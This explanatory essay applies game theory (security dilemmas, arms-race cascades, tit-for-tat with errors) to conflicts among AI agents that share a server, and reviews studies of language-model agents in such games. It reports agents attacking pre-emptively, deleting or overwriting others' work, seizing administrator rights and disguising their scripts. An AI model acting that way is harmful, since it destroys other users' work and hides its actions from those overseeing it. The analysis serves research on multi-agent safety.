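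Learners can handle changing opponents by giving less weight to old evidence. Leibo and colleagues' players continually discarded their oldest experiences. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Common Interest and Fixed Sum Stochastic Games* (Bab and Brafman, 2008) tests an algorithm that chooses its actions based on a sample of recent rounds. Discarding old evidence makes sense for predicting what an opponent will do next, but in a turf war it also removes the early record that could show the fight began by accident.

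### Strangers with different habits

Even two agents with the same interests can interfere with each other if they have learned different conventions. Suppose agents sharing a server can either mark the files they are using with a lock file or work on private copies and merge them later. Each agent gets 4 if both use the same method, but 0 if they use different methods, because they ruin each other's work. Two Friend-Q agents will both try to cooperate, and each will find two combinations worth 4. If each picks a method at random, they will match half the time and earn 2 on average, the same as two agents that guard.

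Bab and Brafman point out that the original Friend-Q gives agents no way to agree on one of several equally good combinations of actions. Their improved version gives all the agents the same ranking of combinations, either built in or established in a preliminary phase. That works for a team with a common designer, but agents that meet by accident may have neither a common ranking nor a preliminary phase in which to establish one.

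Ad hoc teamwork is the research problem of getting an agent to cooperate with unfamiliar partners without agreeing on a method beforehand. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of getting separately trained agents to work together well the first time they meet. An agent trained only with copies of itself is badly prepared for both, because it and its copies can settle on any convention that works, and nothing in training shows them that other conventions exist.

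A learning agent may mistake an unfamiliar peer for an intruder because its experience of peers is too narrow, even if it considers the right explanation and starts with a reasonable prior. Suppose the agent and its copies never delete one another's lock files, so it thinks a peer would delete one only 1 percent of the time. It then meets a peer that has learned to delete any lock older than five minutes as left over from a crash. The agent starts with odds of 4:1 that an unknown neighbour is a peer and not an intruder, and thinks an intruder would delete the lock 60 percent of the time. When the lock disappears, the agent multiplies the odds by 0.01/0.6 and becomes 94 percent sure that the neighbour is an intruder. If it had known that peers from elsewhere delete old locks half the time, it would have been 77 percent sure that the neighbour was a peer.

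The peaceful programs in Gallego's experiment could have the same problem. They divide the apples by territory, which works because all ten players run the same code and calculate the same borders. A newcomer programmed to head for the nearest apple would constantly cross those borders, because its code doesn't calculate them. Gallego didn't mix programs in this way, and lists different policies for different agents as future work.

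Littman's soccer results show how much the training partner can matter. The two Q-learning players did equally well against random moves, but only one usually beat the hand-written program. That player turned out to have learned, by luck, a perfect defence against the program, and Littman thought a slightly different opponent would have reversed the result.

### Working out a partner during the encounter

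A learner that has met many kinds of partner can learn to work out what kind a new partner is as they interact. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models, which predict what comes next from everything that has happened so far, to play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. These models can adapt to a partner within a game even though their internal settings stay fixed while they play, which is called in-context learning.

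Each model played half its training games against another learner and half against a simple player whose chance of cooperating depended only on the previous round. The simple player's probabilities were drawn at random for each game. Nobody told the models whom they were facing, but they learned to identify a partner from its moves and adopt the best response to it within the game. Pairs of learners ended up cooperating.

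Two changes to the training made cooperation collapse into mutual defection. In one, the models trained only against another learner, so they had no different kinds of partner to tell apart. In the other, they still met both learners and simple players, but received a description of the simple players and a flag that identified the learners. Weis and colleagues conclude that cooperation depended on the models having to infer what kind of partner they faced from its behaviour.

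The agents came to cooperate through mutual extortion. An agent that adapts to its partner can be extorted if the partner makes cooperation the agent's best response while keeping more of the reward for itself. When the researchers froze one adaptable model and trained a new one against it, the new one learned to do this. When they then trained two extortionate models against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, without either needing to infer that the other had good intentions.

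This result does not show that telling agents about their neighbours makes them fight. The flag was present throughout training, so it changed which skills the models developed, whereas a message on a server reaches an agent whose training is over. The partners also had no goals to explain to each other beyond their scores.

### From grid worlds to language models

The sequence models are the most similar of these learners to language-model agents, which also adapt mainly through what they read while they work. But the sequence models always knew that they had exactly one partner, which made one of two moves in every round, while a language-model agent on a server may not know that anyone else is there. The language-model agent also has habits from a vast amount of text and from training on other tasks, whereas the players in Gathering learned only from the game.

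The lesson about incentives is the part of the Gathering result most likely to carry over. If developers reward an agent only for finishing its own task, and removing a neighbour helps it finish, training can reinforce the removal whatever the agent believes about the neighbour. For this to happen, training must include situations where neighbours get in the way, or ones similar enough for the habit to spread. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) raise a related worry in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that competitive pressure may drive deployed systems towards aggressive behaviour even though each system serves its own user competently.

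Some evidence suggests that scarcity matters for language models too. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a survey, reports that competition emerges when researchers give several language-model agents limited resources or conflicting goals. *ClashBench* also reports higher rates of interference over exclusive resources. Neither repeats the Gathering experiment, in which the researchers gradually varied the supply of a single resource. The closest equivalent would be to vary the amount of memory on a shared server and record how often agents stop each other's processes.

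The foe assumption carries over less well to language models. Foe-Q guards against the other player because its designer labelled that player a foe, and no experience can change the label. The language models in the migration test inferred hostility themselves, and some dropped that inference after exchanging goals. A learner that starts with the foe label but can revise it would match their early behaviour more closely. The damage such a learner causes depends on how much it does before it sees evidence against the label.

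## Why can agents that would both prefer peace end up fighting?

A Foe-Q learner guards because its designer labelled the other player an enemy. But without any such label, some doubt about what the other will do can be enough to make two agents guard, even if each would rather share and thinks the other probably would too.

The two-thirds threshold for sharing in the share-or-guard game follows from the expected payoffs. If p is the probability that the other agent will share, they are

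share: 4p

guard: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Sharing is at least as good as guarding when 4p ≥ 2 + p, that is, when p is at least 2/3. An agent may therefore guard against a neighbour it thinks is probably peaceful.

In terms of the four named payoffs, the threshold is

(P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)]

where P − S is fear, and R − T is what an agent gives up by guarding against a sharer. Here, that is 2/(2 + 1). The threshold falls if a lone sharer has less to lose. For example, if backups let it save work worth 1, the threshold drops to 1/(1 + 1), or one half.

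### When protection looks like a threat

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses the stag hunt to explain why states content with what they have may still arm against each other. In a security dilemma, steps one side takes to protect itself make the other side less secure. People can usually protect their homes without threatening their neighbors, for example by putting bars on the windows, but states often can't avoid threatening others. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could threaten any country with a coast.

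An agent on a server can protect itself in ways that threaten other agents or in ways that don't. A private backup leaves the others with less disk space but doesn't otherwise affect them. A script that stops every unfamiliar process, however, can destroy their work. The agent running the script may want it only for defence, but the others can't see its intentions.

According to Jervis, the fear of being exploited is what most drives the security dilemma. A state that can survive a surprise attack can wait until the other side's intentions are clear, but a vulnerable one may have to act on the first ambiguous sign. He contrasts Britain after the Napoleonic Wars, which could watch minor wars on the Continent calmly, with Austria, which was surrounded by strong powers and claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs. Similarly, an agent with a backup of its work can wait for a second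 or third revert before doing anything drastic, while one whose only copy is on the shared disk has a better reason to lock everyone out after the first.

The security dilemma is worse if the parties don't understand it. Jervis describes a state that assumes everyone knows its weapons are defensive. When another state objects to them, the first sees no innocent reason for the objection and concludes that the other must be planning an attack. He cites the 1949 US Senate hearings on the NATO treaty, where Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation that felt threatened by the treaty should remember the biblical verse about the guilty who flee when nobody is pursuing them.

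Andrew Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) finds that others can rationally become more afraid in response to an arms build-up, even if nobody is biased. In this model, a player doesn't know whether the other is greedy or only wants security, or how much the other fears it.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its new neighbour is greedy and would take over the server even from a peaceful agent. It then finds the neighbour has locked a shared directory. A greedy neighbour would certainly do this. A neighbour that only wanted security would do it if frightened, and the agent thinks there is a 30 percent chance that such a neighbour is frightened. By Bayes' rule, the agent should now put the probability of greed at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3), or 27 percent, so correct reasoning has made it almost three times as suspicious.

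An agent that thinks its own harmlessness is obvious would become much more suspicious. It sees little reason for a peaceful neighbour to be frightened, so it might give a defensive lock from such a neighbour a 5 percent chance instead of 30. Its estimate of the probability that the neighbour is greedy then rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 69 percent. Both agents saw the same lock and began with the same opinion of the neighbour's goals, and they differ only in what they think the neighbour believes about them.

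Restraint can reverse the process if a greedy agent wouldn't imitate it. *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* finds that weak states, and states for which a war or an arms race would be costly, are especially likely to hold back to signal good intentions. A concession without military value doesn't work as a signal, because an aggressor would make it too. Similarly, an agent that leaves its files unlocked gives useful evidence only if a greedy agent would be reluctant to do so.

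Someone who understands the dilemma may mistake an aggressor for a frightened neighbour. Jervis thinks this happened to Britain in the 1930s. British leaders were inclined to believe that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of how they explained the First World War.

### How guarding spreads

The example so far gives both agents the same payoffs. Among the many agents that come and go on a server, some will value protection more than others. If an agent values guarding b points more than the payoff table shows, its threshold for sharing becomes (2 + b)/3. An agent with b = 0.55 will share only if the chance of meeting a sharer is above 85 percent, and an agent with b greater than 1 will always guard.

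Suppose the agents are divided into five equal groups. Each agent meets another at random without knowing the other's group, but all agents know the groups' sizes and thresholds. One group always guards, so at most 80 percent of agents can share.

| Chance of meeting a sharer must exceed | Highest chance this group can expect | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Never shares | – | Guards |
| 85% | 80% | Guards |
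| 65% | 60% | Guards |
| 45% | 40% | Guards |
| 25% | 20% | Guards |

The agents that need more than 85 percent of agents to share can't get that, so they guard. That leaves at most 60 percent sharing, which is too few for the agents that need 65 percent. Once they guard too, at most 40 percent share, and so on until everyone guards. Four groups in five prefer mutual sharing to any other outcome, and no one in those groups thinks most agents are hostile.

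The cascade would not start if the most cautious of these four groups needed only a 75 percent chance of meeting a sharer, because with 80 percent of agents sharing, all four groups would have a high enough chance. This is a fairly small change, since guarding would only have to be worth 0.3 points less to that group. It would make peace possible but not certain, because agents that all expected each other to guard would still all guard.

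The average threshold matters less than one might expect, because the cascade depends on a series of agents, each a little less cautious than the last. The four thresholds in the table average 55 percent. If all four groups instead had the original game's two-thirds threshold, they would be more cautious on average, but they could all share, because 80 percent is above two thirds.

Each agent in the cascade correctly predicts that the others will guard, but it can still misjudge why they do. Because everyone guards, seeing a neighbour guard provides no evidence about which group it belongs to. The chance that the neighbour would have guarded regardless of what it expected remains 20 percent, so an agent that concludes that its neighbour is of this kind will be wrong four times out of five.

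Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, prove a general version of this result, which they trace back to the economist Thomas Schelling. Two players decide at the same time whether to arm, and each knows only its own cost of arming, c. Let d be the loss to a player that stays unarmed when the other arms, and F(c) the probability that the other player's cost is c or less. Everyone arms in the only equilibrium if

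F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible c.

Suppose every player whose cost of arming is below c arms. A player with cost c will then arm too if staying unarmed would lose them, on average, at least as much as arming costs. If this is true for every c, arming spreads from the players with the lowest costs to everyone else, even if very few players would arm regardless of what others do. The condition holds if costs are spread evenly over their range. It fails if most players have high costs, because players with low costs are then too rare to frighten the rest into arming.

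The cascade also requires doubt on both sides. Baliga and Sjöström point out that it can't occur if one player's preferences are common knowledge. Unlike Jervis's explanation, their model doesn't need the players to misjudge anyone's motives.

Baliga and Sjöström show that talk can reduce the probability of an arms race from one to almost zero, if the players that would always arm are rare enough. This is surprising because promises of peace seem worthless when even an agent that plans to guard has a reason to make them. In the share-or-guard game, such an agent gets 3 if the other shares and only 2 if the other guards.

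In their solution, the fairly cautious players send a hostile message and everyone else sends a peaceful one. If two players both send the hostile message, they stay unarmed, because their messages show that neither is the kind that always arms. If one sends a hostile message and the other a peaceful one, both arm. If both send peaceful messages, most players stay unarmed, but a player that always arms will also have sent the peaceful message and will take advantage of this.

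Talk can help by letting cautious agents identify themselves, which leaves a higher proportion of willing sharers among the rest. In the five-group example, if the 85 percent group identifies itself, three in four of the remaining agents are willing to share, which is enough for the group that needs 65 percent. However, cautious agents must have a reason to identify themselves. Talk wouldn't work in this example because a fifth of all agents always guard, so the 85 percent group would earn more by sending the peaceful message and then guarding.

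It also wouldn't work if striking first were very valuable. Baliga and Sjöström note that the game is then more likely to be a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player prefers to attack even if it is sure that the other won't. Administrator rights may make striking first this valuable on a server. An agent that removes everyone else's access can finish its work without having to defend itself again, so it could gain more by acting alone than by sharing.

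### Why they don't strike a bargain

An arms race doesn't have to end in war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that the security dilemma alone does not explain why anyone fights. Because fighting harms both sides, there should be some settlement that both prefer to it, and a good explanation has to identify what keeps them from reaching it.

Suppose the full use of a server is worth 10 to each of two agents. Each would win a fight half the time, but would lose work worth 2 whether it won or not. Each can therefore expect 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 from a fight. Splitting the server's time equally would give each 5, and both would also prefer any other split that gives each more than 3 to fighting.

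Fearon finds two main reasons why rational parties might miss such a bargain. One is that they have private information and a motive to misrepresent it. Suppose the Rust agent has hidden a watchdog on the server that raises its chance of winning to 80 percent. It now expects 6 from a fight, so it turns down an equal division. If the Go agent knew about the watchdog, it would expect nothing from a fight and should accept 3, leaving 7 to its rival. But if the Rust agent mentions the watchdog, the Go agent has no reason to believe it, because an agent without one would say the same to get a better deal. If the Rust agent proved the claim, it would show the Go agent what to disable.

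The other reason is that the agents may be unable to commit to a deal. Two agents might consider using the server on alternate days. But whichever goes first could use its day to remove the other's account, so the other may refuse even if it likes the terms.

Fearon's third explanation, which he finds less convincing, is that some things can't be divided. The migration test looks like such a case, since the server had room for only one language. But parties can often compensate the loser in some other way, take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006) argued that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. Three agents could have drawn lots for the language, for example, but the two losers would still have had the administrator rights to reverse the result. The Mythos 5 agents that held a performance contest overcame this problem, because the losers gave up the codebase even though they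 could have kept fighting.

Both of Fearon's main causes apply only when the parties know there is someone to bargain with. The agents in the migration test did not know this at first, and they had no channel for messages when they found out. This is enough to explain why they did not bargain during their early clashes. Private information could have become an obstacle later, after the agents disguised their scripts, because they could no longer reveal their strength without losing it.

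### One mistake between two reciprocators

If agents meet repeatedly, each can punish the other for breaking a truce, which partly solves the commitment problem. But the threat of punishment also creates a new problem, because an agent may punish the other for an accident.

Tit-for-tat is the best-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player using it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. With payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player, two tit-for-tat players each earn 3 per round as long as neither makes a mistake.

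Now suppose each move comes out wrong with a small probability ε. Player B means to cooperate but defects. In the next round, Player A copies this defection while B copies A's earlier cooperation. They keep swapping roles every round until another error occurs, each earning 5 and 0 in turn, or 2.5 on average.

The next error can help or hurt. If the player about to retaliate cooperates by mistake, both are cooperating again. If the player about to cooperate defects by mistake, both are defecting, and they will keep doing so until a further error returns them to alternating. The pair therefore moves between three conditions:

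| Condition | Average payoff per player | Chance of moving in each round, if errors are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 2ε to alternating |
| Alternating | 2.5 | ε to both cooperating, ε to both defecting |
| Both defect | 1 | 2ε to alternating |

In the long run, the pair must enter mutual cooperation as often as it leaves it. It leaves at twice the rate at which it enters from alternating, so it has to spend twice as much time alternating as cooperating. The same holds for mutual defection. The pair thus cooperates a quarter of the time, alternates half the time and defects a quarter of the time, which gives each player

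¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

The error rate cancels out of this result. Two players that err once in a thousand moves do as badly in the long run as two that err once in twenty, and no better than two that choose at random. Rarer errors only make each condition last longer. If each player errs 1 percent of the time, cooperation lasts about 50 rounds on average, and more than a third of 50-round encounters would pass without an error. The figure of 2.25 therefore matters for agents that share a machine for a long time, not for ones that meet briefly. (In the share-or-guard game, the long-run average also happens to be 2.25, but the players fall to it from 4.)

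Tit-for-tat is famous largely because of computer tournaments. But according to *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grim, 1996), Nowak and Sigmund showed in 1992 that it does not eventually win in a world with random errors or imperfect communication.

Generous tit-for-tat repairs accidents by sometimes ignoring a defection, but if it does this too often, its partner can gain by defecting. Suppose it forgives with probability g, and a partner that normally cooperates defects once. The partner gets 5 instead of 3 in that round, a gain of 2. In the next round it cooperates again, but with probability 1 − g it meets retaliation and loses 3. Defecting brings no expected gain as long as 3(1 − g) ≥ 2, so g can be at most 1/3. A partner that always defected would average 1 + 4g per round, which exceeds 3 only if g is above 1/2, so 1/3 is the stricter limit.

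If two generous players each forgive a defection with probability g = 1/3, a slip leads to about two more rounds of retaliation. If each player slips 1 percent of the time, each averages about 2.97 points per round.

Contrite tit-for-tat uses fault instead of chance to decide when to cooperate. A player that defects without provocation loses its good standing. It regains that standing by cooperating while the other player retaliates once. The retaliating player keeps its own standing because it had a reason to defect, so both players then return to cooperating. At the same error rate, two contrite players average about 2.98. They also don't keep cooperating with a constant defector, because it never regains its standing.

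This works only if both players agree about what happened. The next table compares a slip, in which B defects by mistake, with a misperception, in which B cooperates but A believes B defected. Each cell gives A's move, then B's, with C for cooperating and D for defecting.

| Round | Tit-for-tat, B slips | Contrite, B slips | Contrite, A misperceives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, D | C, D | C, C |
| 2 | D, C | D, C | D, C |
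| 3 | C, D | C, C | C, D |
| 4 | D, C | C, C | D, C |

After the misperception, A retaliates in round 2 for a defection that never took place. B knows it did nothing wrong, so it sees A's move as unprovoked and retaliates in round 3. By then, A thinks B has made amends, so it sees B's retaliation as a new attack. Each player follows the rule correctly and believes it is the victim. The contrite players are now stuck in the same pattern of alternating retaliation as ordinary tit-for-tat players.

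Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *The logic of contrition*, report that when both players use contrite tit-for-tat, it overcomes errors of action much better than ordinary tit-for-tat, but it is vulnerable to errors of perception. *Don't Look Back in Anger* describes this problem in political conflicts, where neither side will apologise because each thinks the other owes it an apology. It adds that standard models of cooperation miss the problem because they assume, usually implicitly, that both players know the same history.

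Clashes between unaware agents are closer to misperceptions than to slips. An agent that unknowingly overwrites another agent's work doesn't know it has anything to regret, so it mistakes the retaliation for an unprovoked attack. It can't show contrition until somebody tells it what it did or it works this out from the record, which may be why apologies came late in the migration test.

Forgiveness doesn't have this weakness, because a generous player may let a defection pass no matter who was at fault. Pavlov, a strategy that repeats its last move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one, doesn't have it either. If one of two Pavlov players defects by mistake, the other switches to defection, both do badly, and both return to cooperation without having to decide who started it. However, Boyd and Mathew (2021) caution that researchers have shown forgiveness and Pavlov to work when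 errors are rare, but haven't shown that they work when misperceptions are frequent.

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* compares the three remedies for random errors in carrying out a move. Generosity works very well against players that haven't adapted to errors, and contrition works even better among players that have. An agent that meets strangers on a server can't assume they have adapted, and many of its errors will be misperceptions, so both considerations favour generosity over contrition. The limit of 1/3 matters because a partner that knows it will be forgiven may take advantage.

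### Language models in a security dilemma

Maxim Chupilkin's *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, published in May 2026, tested language models in a simple security dilemma. In each period, all agents chose simultaneously whether to attack or do nothing. The game ended at the first attack, which Chupilkin calls a war, or after ten periods of peace. Four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Gemini model and a Sonnet model) each played copies of themselves 20 times under each of four conditions, for a total of 320 games.

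In the baseline, two agents played without messages or knowing how long the game would last. The other conditions each changed one thing, by adding a third agent, announcing that the game would last exactly ten periods, or letting the agents post public messages. The rates for individual models below follow from the averages and differences that Chupilkin reports.

| Games ending in war | Baseline | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
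|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

Of the 52 wars in the baseline, 51 began in the first period, before the agents had done anything, so there was no interference to misread. Some of the agents' private reasoning closely fits the security dilemma. One GPT-5 agent explained that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff", which is the same cautious reasoning that makes Foe-Q guard.

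But the agents could also have attacked for gain, because the prompt ranked a lone attack above mutual peace. That made this a prisoner's dilemma, not the share-or-guard game. Another GPT-5 agent gave both reasons, reasoning that attacking would bring the best outcome if the others did nothing and avoid the worst if they attacked. The study therefore can't show how many of these agents would have preferred mutual peace to attacking an undefended victim. A version that ranked mutual peace first would show how often they attack out of fear alone.

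The prompt also gave only the order of the outcomes. It didn't specify whether payoffs add up from period to period, which determines whether a long peace is worth anything. An agent that read the ranking as one payoff for the whole game would have had a good reason to attack immediately. Sonnet's agents reasoned that an attack would give up a series of good outcomes. Some of the difference between models may come from how they interpreted the payoffs rather than how much they trusted the other player.

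The study also classified the agents' private reasoning. In the baseline, 50.8 percent of entries involved cooperation over an unknown horizon and 27.9 percent involved precaution. These are shares of entries rather than agents, and a peaceful game produced twenty entries while one that ended in the first period produced two. Peaceful games made up about a third of the baseline but supplied roughly 84 percent of its entries, so the share of agents that reasoned about precaution was probably much higher than 27.9 percent.

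War was more common with three agents partly because one attacker is enough to start it. A third agent therefore raises the rate even if none of them becomes more aggressive. If each GPT-5 Mini agent attacked half the time, independently of the others, war would break out in 75 percent of games with two agents and 87.5 percent with three. The observed rates were 75 and 95 percent, and over 20 games the second figure is only one or two wars above the prediction. Sonnet never attacked when it faced one other agent but went to war in six of 20 games when it faced two, which the added agent alone can't explain. An agent that shares has to trust every other agent, and Chupilkin found more precautionary reasoning in the three-agent games.

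When the agents knew that the game would last exactly ten periods, every game ended in war. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player gains by attacking in the final period because there is no later cooperation to lose. If both expect this, neither has a reason to hold back in the ninth period, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first. Several agents gave this argument in their reasoning. The result shouldn't apply to the share-or-guard game, since an agent that expects the other to share in the last round loses by guarding. A known deadline should therefore give agents less reason to fear attack where neither would gain from attacking a peaceful neighbour.

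The rate of war fell from 65 to 42.5 percent when agents could send messages. Chupilkin attributes this to signalling, reassurance and informal rules, such as one GPT-5 agent's proposal that whoever wanted to attack should announce it a round ahead. This result needs the most care because agents sent each message together with their move, and the others could read it only in later periods. The whole reduction of 18 wars occurred in the first period, where wars fell from 51 to 33 before any agent had read a message.

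Messages could hardly have made the games more peaceful after the first period. Of the games that survived it, 28 of 29 stayed peaceful to the end without messages, and 46 of 47 did with them. So just having a channel seems to have made the agents less likely to attack. They may have wanted to try talking, or the mention of messages may have made the game look more cooperative. The experiment doesn't show whether a message from one agent can reassure another.

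Each condition used a single prompt, and the word "attack" may have evoked military conflict. Choosing between two labelled moves is also very different from working on a server. The Sonnet model was the most peaceful player in this experiment, yet Sonnet 4.6 was among the most forceful agents in the migration test. Chupilkin presents the experiment as a way to explore mechanisms and generate hypotheses.

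### Language models in repeated dilemmas

Chupilkin's games stopped at the first attack, so they contain no retaliation or forgiveness. Both can occur in studies where language models play the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma. An early one is *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* by Akata and colleagues, first released in 2023. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) cites it and two other studies for the finding that language models, like people, struggle to restore trust after a betrayal. Models that play this way would be vulnerable to accidents, because a partner's mistake looks the same as a betrayal.

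Accidents may also be common. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) measured how often models' moves in ten-round games departed from the nearest standard strategy, such as tit-for-tat. Between 7.3 and 21.2 percent of moves didn't fit, depending on the model, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano at the upper end. If these were random errors by tit-for-tat players, mutual cooperation would last about seven rounds on average at the lowest rate and fewer than three at the highest.

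That reading of the numbers is pessimistic, because a move that doesn't fit a standard strategy isn't necessarily a mistake. The model may be following a more complicated rule or responding to the wording of the prompt. The study treats random errors as a coarse description of why models depart from standard strategies. But a partner trying to predict a model's next move faces the same difficulty whether the odd moves are errors or part of an unfamiliar plan.

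*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) trained classifiers to recognise a player's strategy from its moves. Two simple kinds of classifier were more than 90 percent accurate on clean records, but became less accurate when errors were introduced into 5 percent of moves. A classifier that followed the order of the moves handled the errors better. An agent that judges its neighbour by the number of hostile acts, ignoring what came before each one, may similarly mistake a conditional cooperator for an aggressor.

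Models also differ in how much they cooperate to begin with. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports differences between developers and between generations of models, which matches the wide spread in Chupilkin's baseline. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), language models played a tournament against classical strategies, and both their wins and their lead in score grew with the number of rounds. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player can pull ahead only in rounds where it defects alone, so the growing lead means that the models exploited their opponents more often than the reverse, and is not a sign of lasting peace. According to the same study, instructions in the prompt heavily influence how a model plays.

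These results concern how models choose their moves and how easily others can recognise their strategies. To test whether two models can recover from an accident, researchers could let them settle into cooperation and then interfere once. In some games, they would flip one model's move and tell that model about the change. In others, they would leave the model's move alone but tell its partner that it defected. Models that handle blame like contrite players would make peace quickly after the flipped move but keep retaliating after the false report. Forgiving models would recover from both.

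## How well do current language models work out what another agent is trying to do?

Two agents can recover from an accident more easily if each can tell that it was an accident. In 2018, Rabinowitz and colleagues tried to give a program a related ability with their "machine theory of mind", a neural network that predicted an agent's behaviour from its past episodes. The network learns what to expect from examples, whereas inverse planning assumes that agents pursue their goals fairly efficiently. But the network needs records of the agent it is predicting, and an agent whose files keep changing because of an unknown neighbour has no records of that neighbour.

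Language models get many of their expectations about others from text. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), theory of mind at first seemed to be a by-product of learning language at scale, but critics soon disputed the strong form of this claim. Whether the critics are right depends partly on which ability is tested.

### Answering, predicting and acting

An agent on the sales-report server could show theory of mind by correctly answering whether its neighbour knows that someone is editing the files. It could also predict what the neighbour will do on finding the files changed again. Or it could act on that prediction unprompted, for example by leaving a note before its next edit. Researchers call the ability to answer such questions literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt one's behaviour functional theory of mind.

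Language models have done well for years on some tests of working out what others think or intend. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, published in 2024, compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B with a large sample of people. GPT-4 did better than people at understanding irony and hints. The test on faux pas, in which a speaker upsets someone out of ignorance, was the only one either GPT model failed. LLaMA2-70B, otherwise the weakest model, did better than people on that test.

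The failure to recognize faux pas matters more here than the success with irony, because an agent that overwrites a file without knowing that anyone needs it has committed a kind of faux pas. But a model can fail such a test by drawing the wrong conclusion or by not committing to one, so the researchers built new versions of the test to examine what caused the results. All three models are also several generations old.

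There is less evidence about how well models predict what another agent will do. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes SimpleToM, a 2024 benchmark on which models usually identified a character's mental state correctly but were much worse at predicting what the character would do next. On the server, such a model might correctly identify that its neighbour doesn't know anyone is working there, but still fail to predict that the neighbour will restore the files again. Newer models may have closed this gap.

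### When agents have to use what they know

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured both how well models answer questions and how well they act on the same 300 tasks. The tasks take place in a simulated 3D household, and nearly all are for two or three agents. Each agent can enter only some of the rooms, has some private information and can send only a few messages. In one task, an agent has to open a fridge, and its teammates' success depends on knowing that it is open.

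The agents solve a task if they bring the house into the required state. Afterwards, the researchers ask each agent what another agent knows. They kept only tasks that agents could solve when they all had full information, so most failures should come from how agents handle missing knowledge rather than from the difficulty of moving objects.

The benchmark has a standard half and a hard half. An AI coding agent wrote new tasks for both after seeing examples. Current models had failed 80 percent of the examples used for the standard half and 90 percent of those used for the hard half. The table shows average success per attempt for the four models with complete results.

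| Model | Standard: solves task | Standard: answers belief question | Hard: solves task | Hard: answers belief question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

The other three models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v3.2, solved between 2.5 and 10.8 percent, but some of their runs are missing and count as failures.

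Juneja and colleagues emphasise the results on the hard half of the tasks. No model solved any of these tasks in all three attempts, although the seven models answered 45 percent of the belief questions correctly on average. The researchers conclude that models can often state what their partners know but can't reliably use it.

This gap doesn't appear in the standard half, where the four models in the table solved an average of 28 percent of tasks and correctly answered 27 percent of belief questions. Both Gemini models did better on the tasks than on the questions. On the hard half, solved tasks fell to 5 percent while correct answers rose to 51 percent. Basing new tasks on failed ones would explain the drop in solved tasks, but not the rise in correct answers. The belief questions probably differ in difficulty between the halves, so the size of the gap depends as much on the choice of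 tasks as on the models. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the published percentages and error margins fit about 40 tasks per half, not the full 150.

Juneja and colleagues manually checked 40 failed attempts and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In seven, an agent had information that a partner needed but passed it on only after the partner had acted on a wrong guess. In eight, an agent did its part but never made sure that the teammate who needed to know had heard. An agent that changes a shared file without telling those who depend on it makes the same mistake and may start a conflict.

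EnactToM mainly tests whether agents keep track of what others know. In half the tasks, agents also have private aims, but these don't directly conflict with the shared goal, and no agent is a true adversary. Quan and colleagues designed a word game that comes closer to testing whether models can tell who is on whose side. Five of the six players receive the same word, such as "banana", and the sixth, the spy, receives a different one, such as "apple". Each player sees only its own word, so even the spy has to work out that it is the spy. In each round, the players describe their words without lying, then vote one player out. The spy wins by surviving until two players are left.

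Some agents chose a description and a vote directly, while others first had to estimate every player's role. Judging by the improvements that Quan and colleagues report, this extra step raised the average win rate as spy from about 9.6 to 13.8 percent, and adding a program that checks logical proofs raised it to 17.1 percent. If players were eliminated at random, the spy would survive in a third of games, so the other players were finding spies more often than chance.

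The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mixtral-8x22B and Mistral-Medium, all now old. They seem to have been able to draw useful conclusions about others but didn't do so until the procedure required it. But the extra step also gave them more text to reason in, which may have helped by itself. Winning as the spy also requires a good disguise, not just good conclusions about others.

### A lying scout and a fact that only one agent knows

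Anthropic tested more recent models in August 2026. In one test, an agent makes ten to fifteen decisions about a world it can't see, such as which of two routes to take. It gets reports from four scouts, one of which lies. The agent can identify the liar because the scouts' reports partly overlap, so a false report will eventually contradict an honest one.

Anthropic compared the models' accuracy with that of two simple rules. One averages all the scouts' reports, and the other ignores a scout as soon as its contradictions with two others identify it as the liar. As the liar lied more often, accuracy fell to 0.62 for the Sonnet models, while Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. Across several scenarios, newer models generally closed more of the gap between the accuracy possible when trusting everyone and the accuracy possible when knowing who lies.

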